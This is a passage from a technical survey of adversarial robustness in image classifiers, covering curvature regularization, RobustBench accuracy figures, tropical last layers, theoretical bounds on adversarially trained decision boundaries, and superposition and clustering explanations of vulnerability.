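4. Add γ|∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)|² to the training loss, where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

If the loss is linear near x, the gradient does not change and the penalty is zero. If the loss at distance t along z is 0.5t + κt²/2, its slope rises from 0.5 at x to 0.5 + κh at distance h, which adds κ²h² to the penalty. Averaging over random directions would measure the total curvature, but each direction adds computation. Since the loss curves strongly in only a few directions, and the gradient tends to point along one of them, CURE checks only that one.

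For CIFAR-10, h was 1.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an h of 1.5 changes each value by about 7 brightness levels out of 255, which is close to the size of the attacks in the tests. On the 0-to-255 scale that the paper mentions, the change would be only 0.03 of a level, which seems too small to be intended.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues support the method with a bound that treats the loss near x as quadratic. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the label, g the gradient at x, and ν the largest curvature of the loss, assumed positive. The smallest successful change then has length at least

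(|g|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/|g|²) − 1).

With |g| = c = 1, the bound is 0.73 for ν = 1 and 0.5 for ν = 4, compared with 1 for a linear loss. It is exact if the gradient points in the most curved direction. The bound depends on the curvature of the loss on the way to the boundary, not on the curvature of the boundary itself, which the section on measurements described.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where a 20-step gradient attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. CURE fine-tuned an ordinary trained network for 20 more passes through the data. The figures for adversarial training come from an earlier paper by another group.

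| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no attack | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, no attack | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On SVHN, with changes of up to 12 levels, CURE reached 28.4% accuracy under attack, and adversarial training reached 33%. A flat loss can also make gradient-based attacks fail without moving the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried stronger attacks on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet. Its accuracy was 41.1% against a 100-step attack and 44.5% against SPSA, which does not use the network's gradients, so most of the improvement seems real.

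"Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa" concludes that reduced curvature drives the robustness of adversarially trained networks. Its experiment shows that penalising the curvature of the loss can give a network most of the benefit of adversarial training without minimising its loss on adversarial examples. The experiment is weaker evidence about the shape of the boundary. A linear classifier has a flat boundary but a curved logistic loss, so the penalty can be positive even when the boundary has no curvature to remove. Higher accuracy under attack also means that the boundary moved away from many images. Separating the effects of distance and curvature would require networks whose boundaries are equally distant from the images but differently curved.

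*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a later version of this approach, which penalises a proven upper limit on the whole network's curvature. If no layer can stretch distances, this limit is the sum of the layers' individual limits.

### Robust accuracy by 2026

Robust accuracy has risen substantially since 2018. The public leaderboard RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 network classifies 75.3% of test images correctly when the attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. The best ImageNet network reaches 62.1% with a limit of 4 levels. The newest entries date from 2024.

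These networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. The two leaders reach 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 78.8% on ImageNet, while the best ordinary networks reach 99.5% and 91.0%. Bunzel compared all the robust networks on these leaderboards with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found an average gap of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

Much of the progress came from additional training images produced by diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reached 75.0% on CIFAR-10 using 50 million generated images. For a smaller transformer, accuracy against a 40-step attack rose from 56.9% with only real images to 73.8% when 90% of the images were generated. This gain did not require a curvature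 penalty, and it fits Prach and Lampert's finding that robustness on CIFAR-10 is limited by data.

Recent gains from other changes are smaller. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that using a diffusion model's internal features as an additional training signal raised one WideResNet's robustness from 67.3% to 67.9%. Robustness may also have a ceiling below 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier research in which CIFAR-10 robustness levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people.

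### Tropical decision boundaries

Another way to reshape the boundary is to change the network's last layer. Pasque, Teska and colleagues (2024), in *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks*, use a distance from tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics in which taking a maximum replaces addition. The tropical distance between x and y is

max(xᵢ − yᵢ) − min(xᵢ − yᵢ),

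where the maximum and minimum run over all coordinates i. The last layer stores one learned reference point per class and picks the class whose point is closest to the image's features, which are the outputs of the layer before.

For example, suppose an image has features (4, 1, 0), and the reference points are (0, 0, 0) for class A and (3, 3, 0) for class B. The differences from A are 4, 1 and 0, so the distance is 4 − 0 = 4. The differences from B are 1, −2 and 0, so the distance is 1 − (−2) = 3. B is closer, so the network assigns the image to class B. Adding the same number to every feature of the image changes neither distance.

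In feature space, the boundary consists of flat pieces. It can also contain a full-dimensional region of ties, but only if the difference between two reference points has two equal coordinates, as it does here. Almost every choice of reference points avoids this. Since ReLUs can compute maxima and minima, a ReLU network with a tropical last layer is still a ReLU network, so its boundary is not fundamentally new.

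Pasque and colleagues tested the layer on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for networks based on ResNet-50. SLIDE changes the input by at most 1.74, measured as the sum of the absolute changes. PGD is a multi-step gradient attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

| Attack | Ordinary | Tropical | Ordinary, adversarially trained | Tropical, adversarially trained |
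|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 70.9% | 68.0% | 68.3% |
| SLIDE | 45.5% | 48.2% | 57.7% | 57.4% |
| PGD, Euclidean size 0.87 | 11.4% | 26.6% | 32.5% | 32.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 14.5% | 39.9% | 14.7% | 33.7% |
| PGD, 4 levels per pixel value | 13.3% | 28.5% | 34.9% | 35.3% |
| SPSA, 4 levels per pixel value | 16.2% | 40.1% | 44.8% | 45.2% |

The tropical layer helped the ordinary network against every attack and added almost no training time. After adversarial training, it made a clear difference only against Carlini–Wagner, and on SVHN the tropical network was less accurate than the ordinary one against both PGD attacks.

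The largest gains probably reflect failures of the attack. On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack raised the error rate to 99% for the ordinary network but only 6% for the tropical one. Yet PGD, limited to changes of Euclidean size 2.8, raised the tropical network's error rate to 28%. Carlini–Wagner therefore missed adversarial examples for at least a fifth of the test images, even though the changes it found for other networks were often larger than 2.8. It probably missed them because a maximum and a minimum depend on only two features at a time, so the gradient gives little information about the others. Pasque and colleagues themselves suggest that the attack may be unable to find the best change. An attack designed for the tropical layer would give a better estimate of the distance to the boundary.

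### How far adversarial training moves the boundary

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares two ideal two-label classifiers. The Bayes classifier picks the more probable label at every input, which gives the lowest possible ordinary error. The adversarial classifier minimises the probability of an error when an attacker can move each input by less than ε. The paper measures the distance between their decision regions as the greatest distance from any point in one region to the other region, within a bounded part of the space.

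Their main theorem has three assumptions:

- The probability densities of the two classes are continuous, and their sum is positive everywhere.
- Near the Bayes boundary, the densities are Lipschitz, and the difference between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.
- The Bayes boundary is locally Lipschitz, which allows corners but not cusps.

The two regions are then at most C√ε apart, where C does not depend on ε. If the Bayes boundary also has bounded curvature, they are at most a constant times ε apart. Examples in the paper indicate that neither power of ε can be improved.

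The square root follows from a rough calculation in the plane. An attacker can exploit a strip along the boundary whose area is proportional to ε times the boundary's length. Cutting off a corner at depth s shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to s, which reduces the strip's area by about εs. The cut also gives the less probable label to an area of about s², where the densities differ by about s, and this adds about s³ to the error. Cutting deeper helps until s³ is about εs, so s is about √ε. Shifting a smooth boundary by s changes its length only in proportion to s times its curvature. Per unit of length, this reduces the strip's area by about εs times the curvature and adds about s² to the error, so the best shift is proportional to ε.

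An earlier bound by two members of the group was proportional to ε^(1/(d + 2)). For dimension d = 784, reducing ε by a factor of 100 lowers that bound by only 0.6%, but lowers the new bounds by factors of 10 and 100. However, the constants in the new bounds grow with the dimension, typically as a polynomial.

The theorem allows any region as a classifier, so it does not show that a network of practical size can find a good one. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training data, but the number of samples must grow at least as fast as about ε^(−1.5d), which is on the order of 10¹¹⁷⁶ for ε = 0.1 and d = 784. The density assumption also excludes images that lie exactly on a thin data manifold.

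### The cost of a boundary inside the data

A boundary can be close to the best ordinary one and still pass near many inputs. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study the probability B that a random input is attackable within r, which they call the boundary susceptibility probability. Let E₀ be a classifier's ordinary error minus the error of the Bayes classifier, and let E be its error under attack minus the same quantity. For every two-label classifier and every data distribution,

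(E₀ + B)/2 ≤ E ≤ E₀ + B.

For example, if E₀ is 2% and 10% of inputs are attackable, an attacker raises the excess error to somewhere between 6% and 12%.

They then work out the smallest worst-case E that any learning method can guarantee from n examples, known as the minimax rate. They assume that the inputs fill the d-dimensional unit cube with a density between two positive constants, and that the probability η(x) of the positive label has smoothness β, where β = 1 roughly means Lipschitz. A margin condition limits the share of ambiguous inputs: η is within t of 1/2 with probability at most a constant times t^α. The theorem also restricts the combinations of α, β and d. Up to constant factors, the best guarantee is

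n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ψ(r).

The first term is the usual error from learning with limited data. The second is the error caused by the attack, and it remains even if the learner knows the data distribution exactly. If αβ < 1, then ψ(r) = r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)). If αβ > 1, ψ(r) is proportional to r, and at αβ = 1 it can have an extra logarithmic factor. If smoothness varies between coordinates, the first term depends on the harmonic mean and the second on the least smooth coordinate, so making the other coordinates smoother cannot reduce the order of the error caused by the attack.

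To see where ψ comes from, suppose that η crosses 1/2 within an interval of width h. A classifier can ignore the crossing and use one label across the interval, which adds about h^(β+1) to its ordinary error. Or it can use both labels, which makes inputs within about r of the change attackable. The two options add equal error when h is about r^(1/(β+1)). With β = 1 and r = 0.01, a robust classifier should ignore details narrower than about 0.1, ten times the attack size. If α = 0.5, the total added error is about 0.03, ignoring constants.

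Zhang and colleagues also show that, for some attack sizes, a method with the best rate for ordinary error cannot have the best rate under attack. But their rates are uninformative for raw images of this smoothness, because the first term is 0.98 when d = 784, β = 1, α = 0.5 and there are 60,000 examples.

### Learning a classifier with little boundary near the data

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, give an algorithm that controls the same probability, which they call boundary volume. They assume inputs follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, but make no assumption about how the two labels are assigned. A classifier has boundary profile K if at most a fraction Kr of inputs lies within distance r of its boundary, for every r. K = 1 is enough for any flat boundary, but convex regions may need K of order d^(1/4).

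For given K, r and ε, the algorithm learns a classifier with boundary volume at most a constant times Kr. Its error is at most ε above the lowest error of any classifier with profile K. (Here ε is an error tolerance, not an attack size.) If Kr is at most of order ε, the running time is d raised to a power of about K²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. This nearly matches a known lower bound for a broad class of algorithms that learn equally accurate classifiers without any robustness guarantee, so robustness adds little computation in this setting.

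Older algorithms fit a polynomial to the labels and use its sign, but the resulting boundary may pass close to most inputs. Calculating how much a polynomial can vary within a ball is too hard in general, so Lange and colleagues add an extra coordinate a, which represents a radius. They look for a polynomial Q(x, a) that meets three conditions on average:

- Q(x, 0) is close to the label, coded as 0 or 1.
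- Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r) is at most of order Kr.
- Q changes at least as fast with a as it does in any direction of x.

If the last condition held everywhere, moving x by up to r could not raise Q(x, 0) above Q(x, r) or lower it below Q(x, −r). The final step smooths Q and labels an input by whether its score exceeds a random threshold between 0 and 1. An input is attackable only if the threshold falls within the range of scores around it, as in the earlier count of final biases, so an input with a narrow range is unlikely to be attackable.

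The algorithm is not practical for images. Even with K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 100 before logarithmic factors and constants, and 784¹⁰⁰ is about 10²⁸⁹. The normal distribution is also a poor model of photographs.

### Features that share dimensions

Two explanations place the cause of adversarial examples in the network's hidden layers. Both are compatible with the boundary being close to the images, and are meant to explain why it is close. Suppose the features of an image x are a distance m from the boundary in feature space, and the layers that compute them have Lipschitz constant L. Then x is at least m/L from the boundary in image space. A hidden layer can therefore bring the boundary closer by placing images near it in feature space or by magnifying small changes to the image. These explanations compete with ones based on the dimension of the data or the number of training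 examples.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that networks magnify changes because they represent more features than they have dimensions. In this arrangement, called superposition, the directions for different features cannot all be perpendicular, so each feature slightly affects the others. This rarely matters when few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together.

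If 100 directions of length 1 share 20 dimensions, the overlap between two of them (their dot product) has a root mean square of at least 0.2. A feature that overlaps by 0.2 with each of the 99 others responds to all of them, and the gradient of its response has length √(1 + 99 × 0.04), or about 2.2. Without overlaps the length would be 1, so an attacker needs less than half the change to produce the same response. The codimension argument in the previous section used the same arithmetic.

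Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They changed the amount of superposition by varying how often features were active, since networks pack in more features when each is rarely active. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, apart from a dip when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. They also tested the reverse and found that adversarial training reduced superposition. The average overlap between features was about twice as large in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

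This is good causal evidence for the toy networks, but these networks have no labels and so no decision boundary. An attack succeeds to the extent that it increases the reconstruction error. The first intervention changes the data as well as the superposition, although Gorton and Lewis expect the change in data to work against the effect they found.

Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real network, so for ResNet18 the researchers tested only the effect of robustness on superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features out of a large set, on ImageNet networks with different levels of adversarial training. The autoencoders rebuilt activity more accurately in more robust networks, which the researchers interpret as a sign of less superposition. Activity could also be easier to rebuild because it is simpler, even if the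 features overlap just as much. In another test, multi-step adversarial examples activated an average of 351 autoencoder features in the last group of layers, compared with 126 for unaltered images.

Superposition cannot be the only cause of adversarial vulnerability, because Tanay and Griffin's experiments showed that linear classifiers, which have no hidden layer, can still be easy to attack. Gorton and Lewis accept that real networks may have other causes of vulnerability but think superposition may be the main one.

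### Tight clusters in the hidden layers

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, attribute this vulnerability to how ordinary training arranges the classes in the hidden layers. Their remedy, first proposed in 2025, is to train one layer at a time. For each layer, they divide the sum of squared distances between images of different classes by the same sum for images of the same class. The training loss penalises any difference between this ratio and a target slightly above 1. It also includes the classification error of a temporary output layer with fixed random weights. They then freeze the layer and train the next one.

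The experiments used networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, tested on MNIST and on greyscale CIFAR-10 images reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. These networks classified unaltered images about as accurately as ordinarily trained networks did, and their accuracy fell more slowly under attack, especially when the label was read from a deeper layer.

However, Ren and colleagues used weak attacks: random noise and the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. In the 2018 experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-18 kept 38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the single-step method, with changes of up to 4 levels, but only 0.2% against a 20-step attack of the same size. The layer-by-layer method also replaces the whole training procedure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of clustering.

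Tight clusters in a hidden layer do not guarantee that the decision boundary is far from the inputs. Suppose two inputs on a line, 0.01 and −0.01, have opposite labels, and a hidden unit computes tanh(1000x). The features are almost exactly 1 and −1, so the hidden layer separates the classes well. But the boundary is still 0.01 from each input, because the unit magnifies small changes near zero by a factor of 1,000. To guarantee robustness, a method that tightens clusters would also have to limit this magnification.
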